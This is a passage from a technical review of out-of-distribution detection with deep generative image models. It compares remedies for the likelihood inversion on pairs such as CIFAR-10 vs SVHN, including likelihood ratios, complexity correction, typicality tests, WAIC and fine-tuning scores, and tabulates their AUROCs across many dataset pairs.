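They also separated the two terms of the flow's likelihood. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for out-of-distribution images, but the term for how much the flow stretches space was much higher and outweighed it. The stretching term therefore seemed to explain SVHN's higher likelihood. To test this, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so that the stretching term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, which overturned that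 explanation. Controlled experiments like this are practical when a study focuses on a single pair.

Two other groups reported the inversion at about the same time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, measured an AUROC of 0.075 for a Glow with default settings, so the reduced size of the Glow in the first experiment is unlikely to have caused the inversion. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports 0.158 for a PixelCNN++.

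The second of these papers also tried a remedy, which was to show the model some outliers during training. The researchers fine-tuned the PixelCNN++ for two epochs on CIFAR-10 together with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. For an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; n + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

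where nll is the negative log-likelihood and $n$ the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood is higher by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of the SVHN images would have flagged 87% of the CIFAR-10 images. The method also needs a large supply of other images, so Ren and colleagues left methods of this type out of their comparison.

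### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for SVHN's higher likelihoods, which is easiest to see in one dimension. If a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its log-density at $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/2$. Data with mean 0 and variance $v$ then has an average log-density of the same constant minus $v/2$, so data with a variance of 0.5 gets a higher average than data from the distribution the model learned.

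For images, they approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assume that both datasets have their mean there. If $p^*$ is the training distribution and $q$ the other one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)$ describes how the log-likelihood curves at the mean, and $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-likelihood curves downwards, as it does around the peak of a Gaussian, the dataset with less variance has the higher average log-likelihood.

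For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature reduces to one weight per colour channel. With the measured variances of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, added up over all pixel positions, the difference in favour of SVHN becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\alpha_1^2(61.9 - 49.6) + \alpha_2^2(59.2 - 52.7) + \alpha_3^2(68.1 - 53.6)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps to, and the $\alpha$s depend on the trained weights. CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel (in the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" it), and the $\alpha$s appear only as squares, so the result cannot be negative whatever the weights are. This is consistent with the failure of the five-model ensemble. It is also consistent with the problem occurring in only one direction, because swapping the datasets reverses every sign.

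The researchers checked this account's predictions. Of the datasets they compared, ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN the smallest, which matches the order of the likelihoods under the ImageNet model. They also moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance without changing the subject of the picture, and the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

This account is still rough, because the quadratic is accurate only near the mean and the result about signs covers only constant-volume flows. Figures in *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) suggest that pixel variance cannot be the general explanation. The paper compares noise images, where every value is drawn at random from 0 to 255, with flat images, where one value per colour channel is drawn the same way and repeated across the whole picture. Each pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets,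 yet a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 9.38 bits per dimension on the noise and 0.76 on the flat images. The sets differ only in how far neighbouring pixels agree, so that agreement must matter a great deal too.

### Dividing by a second model

Ren and colleagues started from FashionMNIST vs MNIST and noticed that an image's likelihood rose with its share of black pixels (correlation 0.85). Digits leave more of the image empty than clothes do, and empty background is easy to predict. They therefore split an image into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ and assumed the two were independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. A detector should use only $p(x_S)$, but nobody knows in advance which pixels belong to $x_S$.

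Their solution is to train a second model, with the same architecture, on damaged copies of the training images. In each copy, every pixel value has a probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, of changing to a random other value. The damage should destroy the shapes and leave the general statistics of the background. The score is the log of the ratio between the two models' likelihoods:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

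where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, that part cancels and only the semantic part is left. A low ratio indicates an OOD image.

On FashionMNIST vs MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The ratios for clothes were mostly positive, while those for digits clustered around zero, so the model trained on intact clothes predicted digits hardly better than the one trained on damaged clothes. Plots of each pixel's contribution also supported the explanation, showing that the background dominated the likelihood and the object dominated the ratio. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The background is harder to identify in those photographs, so this pair supports the mechanism less directly.

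The same paper also tests the ratio on DNA sequences, the problem that motivated the work. The researchers trained a model on sequences from bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood followed the share of G and C in a sequence, much as it had followed the share of black pixels in an image. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, a much smaller gain than on the images, but enough to show that the idea is not limited to two image datasets.

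### Subtracting complexity

Serrà and colleagues compared twelve datasets and found that simple images had high likelihood whatever they showed, a pattern that two or three datasets would hardly have revealed. Under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, flat colours had the highest likelihood, followed by the greyscale datasets, which have empty backgrounds. Traffic signs, TinyImageNet and noise had the lowest.

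To test this, they took noise images, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size, and enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew. But averaging also reduces the variance of the pixels, so this experiment cannot separate complexity from Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation. Xiao and colleagues' tests with flat and noisy images do separate the two, and the results favour complexity.

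As a measure of complexity, Serrà and colleagues use the size $L(x)$ of the image after lossless compression with a standard format such as PNG, in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They conclude that one could throw away the trained model, use the compressed size alone, and detect OOD images about as well or as badly. Their score subtracts it:

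$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension. Suppose that a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 3.0 under the compressor, and that a photograph of a horse takes 3.5 and 5.0. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score is −0.6 and the horse's is −1.5, so the house number correctly comes out as more OOD. The model's advantage over a general-purpose compressor is larger for the kind of image it was trained on.

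This too is a likelihood ratio, since a compressor that uses $L$ bits implicitly assigns a probability of $2^{-L}$. Unlike the ratio of Ren and colleagues, it needs no second network and has no settings to tune. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow and from 0.083 to 0.929 with PixelCNN++.

The near pairs improved much less, because correcting for complexity does little to separate datasets that are about equally complex. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the score reached 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even the 0.736 overstates how well the score separates the two datasets, because CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 against the training images. On CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet with PixelCNN++, the score did worse than the plain likelihood, at 0.589 against 0.642.

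### Testing for typicality

Another explanation is that the likelihoods are right but the one-sided threshold is wrong. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet practically every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it, in a region called the typical set. The log-density at the centre exceeds that of a typical sample by about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. A point near the centre therefore has an unusually high likelihood, even though the distribution would practically never produce it.

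Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that SVHN is such a case, since a model of CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. They flag a batch of $M$ images if its average negative log-likelihood is too far from the usual value in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

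$H$ is the model's entropy, which they estimate by the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set $\epsilon$ without OOD data, they draw 50 batches of the same size from held-out ID images and take the 99th percentile of the left-hand side. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test detected with Glow. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of ID batches.

| Pair | 2 images per batch | 10 images | 25 images |
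|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet vs SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet vs CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These figures are not comparable with AUROCs for single images. Averaging over a batch cancels much of the variation between images, so a shift too small to detect in one image becomes obvious in a batch of 25. Averaging also assumes that the whole batch comes from one source, which is not true when a camera records one strange object among thousands of ordinary ones.

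Nalisnick and colleagues themselves report another limit of the test. It reduces each image to its likelihood, so it cannot tell two datasets apart if they have the same likelihoods. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, it detected only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. On CelebA vs CIFAR-10 with Glow, the two likelihood histograms nearly coincided. They also nearly coincided on FashionMNIST vs notMNIST with a PixelCNN, where the test detected 1% of batches at all three sizes, although with a VAE it detected 99% or more.

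### Disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues train several models and penalise images on which they disagree. Their score borrows a formula from statistics, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are computed across five models trained from different starting weights, and a low score indicates an OOD image. All five models trained on the same ID images, so they should assign similar likelihoods to new images from that source. But their training doesn't constrain the likelihoods they assign to images of house numbers, so these can differ from model to model. The averaged ensemble that failed in the first experiment had no variance term.

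With Glow, WAIC raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.075 to 1.00, and on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA from 0.756 to 0.997, although Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result. WAIC's success puzzled Choi and colleagues themselves, because in a toy experiment with Gaussians it was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, so by the typicality argument it should have accepted SVHN. They also tried a score based directly on typicality, the distance of an image's Gaussian code from the sphere where samples should lie. Its AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but only 0.229 on CelebA. They concluded that typicality could not be the only reason for the inversion.

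One kind of test, which no other dataset can supply, used flipped CIFAR-10 test images. WAIC could not distinguish upside-down photographs from upright ones (AUROC 0.504). Flipping changes only the arrangement of an image's contents and keeps its variance, its complexity and most of its local texture.

### Regret

Xiao and colleagues designed their score for VAEs, whose lower bound on the likelihood depends on the codes that the encoder proposes. Likelihood regret measures how much the best possible proposal would raise that bound:

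$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\, \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau_\phi(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lower bound, $\theta$ is the decoder's weights, and $\tau_\phi(x)$ is the mean and variance that the trained encoder outputs for $x$. To compute the score, one freezes the decoder, optimizes $\tau$ for this one image by gradient steps, and records how much $\mathcal{L}$ increases. The encoder was trained on ID images, so its outputs for them should already be close to optimal, and the increase should be larger for an OOD image.

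Freezing the decoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues let the gradient steps change the decoder too, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 0.195, because the full network can then fit any single image. With the decoder frozen, the AUROC on that pair was 0.876, compared with 0.161 for the plain likelihood. On FashionMNIST vs MNIST it was 0.999, compared with 0.165. CIFAR-10 vs LSUN and CIFAR-10 vs CelebA remained difficult, with AUROCs of 0.691 and 0.714.

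### Repairing a known failure

A pair of datasets can refute a general claim but is not enough to establish one. All of these researchers knew that the likelihood ranks CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the wrong order before they tested their scores on that pair, so success may show only that they fixed this failure. The table compares their scores on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with the crudest fix, which is to reverse the sign of the likelihood.

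| Remedy | Model | Plain likelihood | Sign reversed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | 0.842 | 0.758 |
| Likelihood ratio | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Input complexity | PixelCNN++ | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Input complexity | Glow | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.950 |
| WAIC | Glow | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.161 | 0.839 | 0.876 |

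WAIC is the only remedy that beats the reversed sign by more than 0.04, and outlier exposure does worse than the reversed sign. The likelihood ratio varies enough between training runs that a single run could easily score below 0.905.

Showing that the reversed likelihood is a poor detector requires a pair of datasets that the plain likelihood already ranks correctly. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that outlier exposure raised the AUROC of PixelCNN++ from 0.764 to 0.909 on CIFAR-10 vs LSUN, where reversing the likelihood would give 0.236. On CIFAR-10 vs traffic signs with Glow, the complexity score of Serrà and colleagues reached 0.931, while the reversal would give 0.391. Both image pairs that Ren and colleagues used are inverted, so their results on bacteria are better evidence that their likelihood ratio does more than reverse the likelihood.

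The known failure can also influence how a method is tuned. Ren and colleagues were careful to keep SVHN out of the tuning, and chose the settings of their background model for CIFAR-10 using greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They picked these because the first experiments had shown that converting an image to greyscale raises its likelihood. The tuning and test data were therefore different images that trigger the same known failure.

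Even on the familiar pair, a fix may depend on the model it was designed for. Xiao and colleagues applied the likelihood ratio to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.265. They suggest that a VAE, which compresses the whole image into a small code, does not model single pixels closely enough for the comparison with a background model to work. The complexity score corrected the inversion on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.912 using PNG, which is better than likelihood regret. But it scored 0.032 on pure noise, which the VAE's plain likelihood separates perfectly from CIFAR-10. Under this VAE, noise takes only 1.86 more bits per dimension to encode than CIFAR-10 does, compared with 5.33 more under Glow. The compressed sizes differ by more than the VAE's likelihoods do, so subtracting them makes noise appear more in-distribution than CIFAR-10.

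## The case for many pairs

Each of these remedies relies on an assumption about how OOD images will differ from ID images. Ren and colleagues expect new shapes on a similar background. Serrà and colleagues expect a general-purpose compressor to account for whatever makes an image easy to model. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, warn that such assumptions may impair detection of unanticipated data. Testing only on the pair that inspired an assumption cannot show where it fails. Chen and colleagues therefore argued in 2021 that a general detector has to handle images from any source, so anyone who claims to have one must test it on a large collection of pairs.

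Their own results suggest how much a small collection can miss. The plain likelihood failed on 28 of their 92 pairs. Someone who tested it on two pairs drawn at random from the 92 would have a 48% chance of seeing no failure. With ten pairs, the chance would be about 2%. Researchers do not draw pairs at random, and they now know to try CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. But nobody knows in advance where a new score will fail, so the calculation is roughly right for a new score.

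A large collection of pairs also gives developers less room to choose favorable ones. Dauncey and colleagues point out that a detector can appear to perform very well because its developers reported only certain OOD datasets or tuned its settings to them. If a benchmark includes every pairing of a fixed list of datasets, developers can't leave out the pairs on which their detector does badly without readers noticing.

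### Ninety-two pairs and a rule for admission

Chen and colleagues used 14 datasets and tested pairs in both directions. The benchmark contains 92 of the 182 possible ordered pairs, about ten times as many as earlier collections.

Chen and colleagues admit a pair of datasets to the benchmark only if a classifier can tell the two apart almost perfectly. They train a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, on labelled examples from both datasets and require an AUROC of at least 0.999, which means it misorders at most one in a thousand comparisons between an image from one dataset and an image from the other. They call such a pair "simply-classified".

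The classifier shows that the two datasets in a pair can be separated. It trains on the OOD data, so it isn't competing with the detectors. When a detector does badly on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, its developers can argue that the datasets overlap and that no detector could do much better. They can't argue this for an admitted pair, because a fairly ordinary network trained on both datasets can separate the images almost perfectly.

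With three model families (a VAE, a PixelCNN and RealNVP), the plain likelihood had a mean AUROC of about 0.70. This is better than the well-known pairs suggest, because on most of the 92 pairs the likelihood is usually higher for in-distribution images. Reversing the likelihood did about as well as most of the published remedies on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, but it would give a mean AUROC of only about 0.30 over all the pairs.

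WAIC, which had reached 1.00 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in its first tests, averaged between 0.75 and 0.84. A simpler rule did better. It finds the share $r(x)$ of training images that have a lower likelihood than the test image, and uses

$$S(x) = \left|r(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

as the OOD score. An image whose likelihood is near the middle of the training images' likelihoods scores close to 0, and one at either extreme scores close to 0.5. This two-sided rank is a form of the typicality test that works on single images, and it averaged between 0.84 and 0.90. It needs only one trained model, whereas WAIC needs several.

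The most striking reversal came from a detector built on a classifier. The Mahalanobis detector takes the features $f(x)$ that a trained classifier computes for an image and measures how far they lie from the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of the features. On the usual pairs this detector looks nearly perfect. Havtorn and colleagues list AUROCs from earlier papers of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.986 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST, and Chen and colleagues measured 0.982 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. On Omniglot vs FashionMNIST it scored 0.382, which means that more often than not it rated a clothing image as more typical of Omniglot than one of Omniglot's own handwritten characters.

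Part of the trouble may be that Omniglot has only 20 images for each of its 1,623 classes, which gives a classifier little to learn from. More generally, *Position*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, argues that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on ID classes to identify OOD images. On that view, the classifier's success on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 was partly luck, because the features that distinguish digits happened to respond differently to animals and vehicles.

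### MNIST, Omniglot and inverted images

MNIST vs Omniglot is a useful addition to the familiar pairs because both datasets show handwritten strokes on an empty background. The difference in empty space that distorts likelihood scores on FashionMNIST vs MNIST is much smaller here. Chen and colleagues plotted full ROC and precision-recall curves for this pair, using a VAE as the backbone, and their own scores performed much better than the older ones.

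ROC and precision-recall curves give partly the same information. If one detector has a lower false positive rate than another at every true positive rate, it also has higher precision at every recall, given the same mixture of test images.

Havtorn and colleagues found that the difficulty of telling Omniglot and MNIST apart depends heavily on how the images are prepared. Omniglot's images are mostly white with dark strokes, while MNIST's digits are light on black. A detector could separate them by brightness alone, which Havtorn and colleagues say makes the task "artificially easy". They therefore also made an inverted version, replacing every pixel value $v$ with $255 - v$, and tested both.

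They compared the plain likelihood with a new score for hierarchical VAEs. These models have several layers of hidden codes, $z_1$ to $z_L$, where the lowest code holds most of the fine detail and the higher ones describe the image more abstractly. The ordinary lower bound on the likelihood, $\mathcal{L}$, takes all the codes from the image. A looser bound, $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, takes only the codes above layer $k$ from the image and lets the model fill in the lower ones as it would for its training data. The score is the difference:

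$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x)$$

A model trained on FashionMNIST can fill in plausible details for a shoe, so the difference between the image and its reconstruction stays small. The difference grows when the image is a digit, because the model fills in details of clothing. The table gives AUROCs for the Omniglot pairs.

| ID data | Omniglot version | Plain likelihood | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ |
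|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | inverted | 0.862 | 0.944 |
| FashionMNIST | original | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | inverted | 0.261 | 0.954 |

Under a model of FashionMNIST, the plain likelihood detects the original Omniglot fairly well but tends to be higher for inverted Omniglot than for FashionMNIST itself. So a result on "FashionMNIST vs Omniglot" can count for or against the likelihood, depending on which version is used. With MNIST as the ID data, testing only on the original Omniglot, which has white backgrounds, would suggest that the task is solved, although the inverted version leaves room for improvement.

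Besides the Omniglot pairs, Havtorn and colleagues tested ten greyscale pairs, drawn from datasets that include KMNIST, notMNIST and SmallNORB, a collection of photographed toys. The plain likelihood inverted only one of them, the well-known FashionMNIST vs MNIST. The new score never fell below 0.94 on any greyscale pair, and they describe it as consistent where the likelihood is unreliable. But it did worse than the plain likelihood on some pairs that the likelihood already handled well. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.939 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, and from 0.965 to 0.941 on FashionMNIST vs inverted SmallNORB. Tests on only the known failures would not have shown these losses.

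Their figures are also slightly optimistic, because for each OOD dataset they report results for the value of $k$ that gave the highest AUROC. A user without OOD data could not choose $k$ this way. They suggest taking the $k$ at which a new image departs most from ID images, but they did not use this rule for the tables.

Detectors that use class labels also do well on MNIST vs Omniglot. In *Opening Deep Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Vendramini, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) fit a simple density model for each digit to the features of a trained classifier. They obtained an AUROC of 0.97 on Omniglot and 0.99 on KMNIST. An earlier paper reported 1.00 on Omniglot for ODIN.

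Using Omniglot as the ID data turns the usual problem around. Its thin strokes on an empty background are among the simplest images in the collection, so most OOD images are more complex and a model of Omniglot will tend to give them lower likelihood anyway. The plain likelihood then needs no correction for complexity, and correcting can do harm. With the score of Serrà and colleagues, the gap between an OOD image and an ID image is

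$$\left[-\log_2 p(x_{\text{out}}) + \log_2 p(x_{\text{in}})\right] - \left[L(x_{\text{out}}) - L(x_{\text{in}})\right]$$

with every term in bits per dimension. The first bracket is the gap that the likelihood already provides, and the second is the difference in compressed size. When the OOD image is the simpler of the two, the second bracket is negative and subtracting it helps. When the OOD image is more complex, subtracting it shrinks a gap that was already in the right direction.

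Suppose that an Omniglot character takes 0.2 bits per dimension under the model and 0.5 under the compressor, and that an MNIST digit takes 1.0 and 1.5. The likelihood correctly ranks the character as more in-distribution. Subtracting the compressor's bits gives −0.3 for the character and −0.5 for the digit, so the corrected score reverses the ranking. The same arithmetic explains why the complexity score fails on pure noise with a VAE.

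### Comparing a model of each dataset

Chen and colleagues looked for a score without this weakness by first asking what the best possible one would be. Imagine having a second generative model, trained on the OOD dataset. One can then compare the two log-likelihoods of a test image:

$$D(x) = \log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

A low value of $D$ indicates an OOD image. If both models are accurate and the two distributions differ, the average of $D$ over ID images is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{in}}\,\|\,p_{\text{out}})$, which is positive, and the average over OOD images is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{out}}\,\|\,p_{\text{in}})$, which is negative. The average is therefore higher for ID images however simple or complex either dataset is, an ordering that the plain likelihood does not guarantee.

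In the first Glow experiments, SVHN's house-number images took only 0.332 more bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model than under the SVHN model, but that adds up to about 1,020 bits over a whole image. These images are easy to predict under both models, so that effect cancels when the two are compared.

Over the 92 pairs, this comparison had a mean AUROC of 0.991 with VAEs, 0.999 with PixelCNNs and 0.998 with RealNVP. It is useless as a detector, since it needs training data from the source it is supposed to detect, but it is useful as a ceiling for other scores. Ordinary generative models evidently learn enough about their own datasets to separate nearly all the pairs. The older scores therefore have low averages because they use only one side of the comparison, not because the models are too weak.

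Chen and colleagues then replace the OOD model with one that needs no labels. They train a second model $p_\gamma$ on the whole test set, a mixture of ID and OOD images, without telling it which is which. If the training goes well, $p_\gamma$ approximates $\alpha p_{\text{in}} + \beta p_{\text{out}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of the two sources. The log ratio becomes

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\alpha p_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta p_{\text{out}}(x)} = -\log\left(\alpha + \beta e^{-D(x)}\right)$$

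The right-hand side rises whenever $D(x)$ rises, so with perfect models both scores rank the test images identically and have the same AUROC. For a clear ID image with equal shares, the log ratio is about $\log 2$, because the second model spreads its probability over two kinds of image and the image's likelihood falls a little. For an OOD image, the likelihood rises sharply. Chen and colleagues call the method Naive Fine-tune because the second model can start from the weights of the first.

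The method still requires the whole test set at once, which a deployed detector will not have. The researchers therefore tried three restricted versions. In the online version, images arrive in sequence and the model uses only those that have arrived so far. In the second, the model is fine-tuned on 20% of the test data. In the third, they divide the test set into blocks and run the method on each separately. The table gives the mean AUROCs.

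| Method | VAE | PixelCNN | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of each dataset | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Naive Fine-tune, whole test set | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Naive Fine-tune, online | 0.972 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| Naive Fine-tune, 20% of the test data | 0.965 | 0.915 | 0.882 |
| Naive Fine-tune, separate blocks | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.904 |
| Single-shot Fine-tune | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.943 |

The restrictions barely affect the VAE, but the other two families lose 6 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to optimisation, saying that training on too few images does not reach the mixture that the argument depends on.

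### Fine-tuning on one image

Single-shot Fine-tune, the last row of the table, adapts the model to just one test image.

1. Train a model $p_\theta$ on the ID images, and record the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of their log-likelihoods.
2. For a test image $x$, make a copy of the model, $p_\gamma$, with the same weights.
3. Generate a batch of shifted and rotated versions of $x$, and take one training step that raises their likelihood under $p_\gamma$.
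4. Repeat this with new batches until the copy has taken 64 steps.
5. Compute the score, discard the copy and return to $p_\theta$ for the next image.

With the sign chosen so that a higher value means more likely OOD, the score is

$$S(x) = \log \frac{p_\gamma(x)}{p_\theta(x)} + \frac{0.1}{\sigma}\left|\log p_\theta(x) - \mu\right|$$

The first term is the improvement in the image's log-likelihood. The original model has already learned from thousands of images similar to an ID image, so 64 more training steps on that image should change its likelihood little. The model has much more to learn from an OOD image. The second term adds a small penalty if the original likelihood was unusually high or low, as in a typicality test.

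The choice of transformations seems not to matter. Chen and colleagues also tried blurring, noise, cropping, flipping and changes of contrast, and the results stayed within 0.3 points. The number of steps mattered below 64 but hardly at all above it. They chose 64 by comparing AUROCs, which requires OOD data, but this probably gave the method little advantage because the curve is so flat.

Single-shot Fine-tune's high average for VAEs (0.958) is surprising because the method changes the whole VAE, whereas Xiao and colleagues had to freeze the decoder to detect SVHN. The shifted and rotated copies may explain the difference, since they make it harder for the network to memorise one exact image. But the two methods also differ in their number of steps and penalty term, and we can't tell from a mean over 92 pairs which change was responsible.

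Scoring one image takes about 7 seconds, compared with 0.36 seconds for the plain likelihood. A test set of 10,000 images therefore takes more than 19 hours instead of one.

### Twenty pairs with Glow and diffusion models

Dauncey and colleagues arrived at a related score from another direction. If a model takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on an image, the image's log-likelihood rises by approximately

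$$\eta\, \left\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right\|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ contains the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to every weight, so its size predicts how much fine-tuning on the image would help. Computing it takes one backward pass instead of 64 training steps.

The total size turns out to be a poor score, because gradients in different layers differ by orders of magnitude and a few layers swamp the rest. Statistical theory offers a correction, the Fisher information matrix, which rescales the gradient by how much it usually varies. For a Glow with 44 million weights, that matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues approximate it by treating each layer separately. For layer $j$ they compute the squared length of its part of the gradient, $f_j(x)$, and take the logarithm. On held-out ID images these logarithms roughly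 follow a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ they estimate. The OOD score is then

$$S(x) = -\sum_j \log \mathcal{N}\left(\log f_j(x);\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2\right)$$

An image scores highly if its gradients are unusually large or small in many layers. The method has no settings to tune and uses no OOD data.

They tested it on five colour datasets in all 20 ordered pairings, once with Glow and once with diffusion models, and compared it with the typicality test. They also ran both methods on batches of five images from the same source. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for single images, then for batches of five.

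| ID data | OOD data | Glow: typicality | Glow: gradient | Diffusion: typicality | Diffusion: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| SVHN | ImageNet32 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.99 |
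| CelebA | SVHN | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| CelebA | GTSRB | 0.82 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| CelebA | ImageNet32 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 0.35 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
| GTSRB | CelebA | 0.65 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.86 |
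| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.81 |
| GTSRB | ImageNet32 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.67 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.85 |
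| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.96 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.85 | 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| ImageNet32 | GTSRB | 0.55 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| ImageNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| Mean | | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.88 |

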